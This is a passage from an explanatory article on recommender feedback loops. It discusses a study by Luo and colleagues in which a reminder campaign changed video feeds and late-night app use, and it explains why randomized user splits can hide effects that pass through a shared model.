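| Total time in the app | +2.2% | About +0.8 to +1.0% for six weeks, then nothing detectable |
| Time in the app between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.8% | +3.6 to +6.9%, still present in week 8 |
| Time watching live streams | No detectable difference | No detectable difference |
| Share of games videos in the feed | +3.9% | +3.9% |
| Share of celebrity videos in the feed | +1.5% | +0.6% |
| Share of videos about books in the feed | −2.4% | −2.4% |

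The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Luo and colleagues attribute this to a gap in the algorithm's data. If the software underestimates how much a user likes celebrity videos, it seldom shows them, so it gets little data to correct its estimate. In their account, the reminder forced a trial, users responded well, and the next round of training gave them more videos of related kinds. This would be an unplanned version of playing song X again after the greedy rule had dropped it.

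### How strong the evidence for retraining is

Luo and colleagues did not observe the retraining, so they infer it from the feeds. Categories that often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign gained the most in recommendations. Users also watched a larger share of what they were offered, but the increase was not significantly related to how close a category was to celebrity content, as it should have been if the clips had worked like advertisements. The lack of any effect on live streams, which the feed algorithm does not control, also counts against the idea that users became more enthusiastic about the app in general.

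Other findings fit the explanation less well. Games gained far more than celebrity videos, although users had supposedly revealed a liking for celebrities. The algorithm uses the time of day to score videos, so people who stayed up later might have seen a different mix even if the software had learned nothing new about them. Some may also have kept the habit after a week of staying up late. The paper reports the largest changes among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, as its theory predicts, but the differences between groups with different prior exposure are not statistically significant.

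The size of the effect is also surprising. Only 18 percent of treated users received a reminder, against 2 percent of the others. If the whole effect came through the additional viewers, one clip of under thirty seconds raised their late-night use by an amount equal to 93 percent of the average. This figure overstates the proportional increase, because the average includes the third of users who never opened the app at night, and the viewers would have used it more than average anyway. Even so, such a large response to one clip suggests either that the algorithm reacted within days or that the campaign affected users in some way the analysis misses.

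The campaign did not show users what anyone else had chosen, so herding cannot explain the results. They are evidence that a recommender can show people too little of something they want, and that a brief trial can change what it recommends for weeks. The study does not establish whether users were better off, because it measured time in the app, and the extra time was mostly in the middle of the night.

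### Why splitting users can hide the loop

Platforms usually test a change by randomly dividing users into two groups, giving the change to one and comparing the results. The comparison is valid if one user's treatment does not affect another user's outcome. A recommender that learns from all users breaks this condition. When treated users respond to a new kind of video, their responses also train the model that serves the untreated users, and the videos they watch become more popular for everybody.

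Suppose a change would raise viewing by ten minutes a day if every user had it, with four minutes coming from each user's own reaction and six from what the shared model learns. If a tenth of users receive the change, the model learns a tenth as much, so both groups gain about 0.6 minutes through it. The treated group gains 4.6 minutes in total and the untreated group 0.6, so the measured difference is four. If half the users receive the change, the groups gain seven and three minutes, and the difference is still four. Enlarging the treated group does not reveal the full effect, because both groups gain equally from what the model learns and the comparison cancels that gain out.

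Luo and colleagues expect this problem to be small in their experiment. Only a tenth of users were in the campaign, the bonus changed at most about one in 400 of a treated user's daily recommendations, and each user's feed depends mainly on her own history. They call their estimates lower bounds because any leakage would have made the two groups more alike.

In other tests, the leakage could reverse the result. Suppose a platform gives some users a rule that recommends unfamiliar songs. Each of these users loses one point of enjoyment to bad songs, but the good songs they discover add three points for everyone, since both groups share the data. The users with the new rule gain two points and the others gain three. The rule therefore appears to reduce enjoyment by one point, and the platform drops it, although it made everyone better off.

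A short test can also miss the feedback loop. Luo and colleagues note that the platform retrains its models in batches, so a test that ends before the next batch measures only how users respond to the old model. The simulated markets on Amazon took many months to approach their final level of concentration.

To capture the whole feedback loop, an experimenter has to separate the groups' data as well as their users. Music Lab did this by giving each influence world its own counts. A platform could likewise train a separate model for each group, using only that group's behaviour. It would need many groups to measure how much outcomes vary by chance, so each model would learn from only a fraction of the users. With less data, the models would predict less accurately than the platform's usual model and might lock in more easily.
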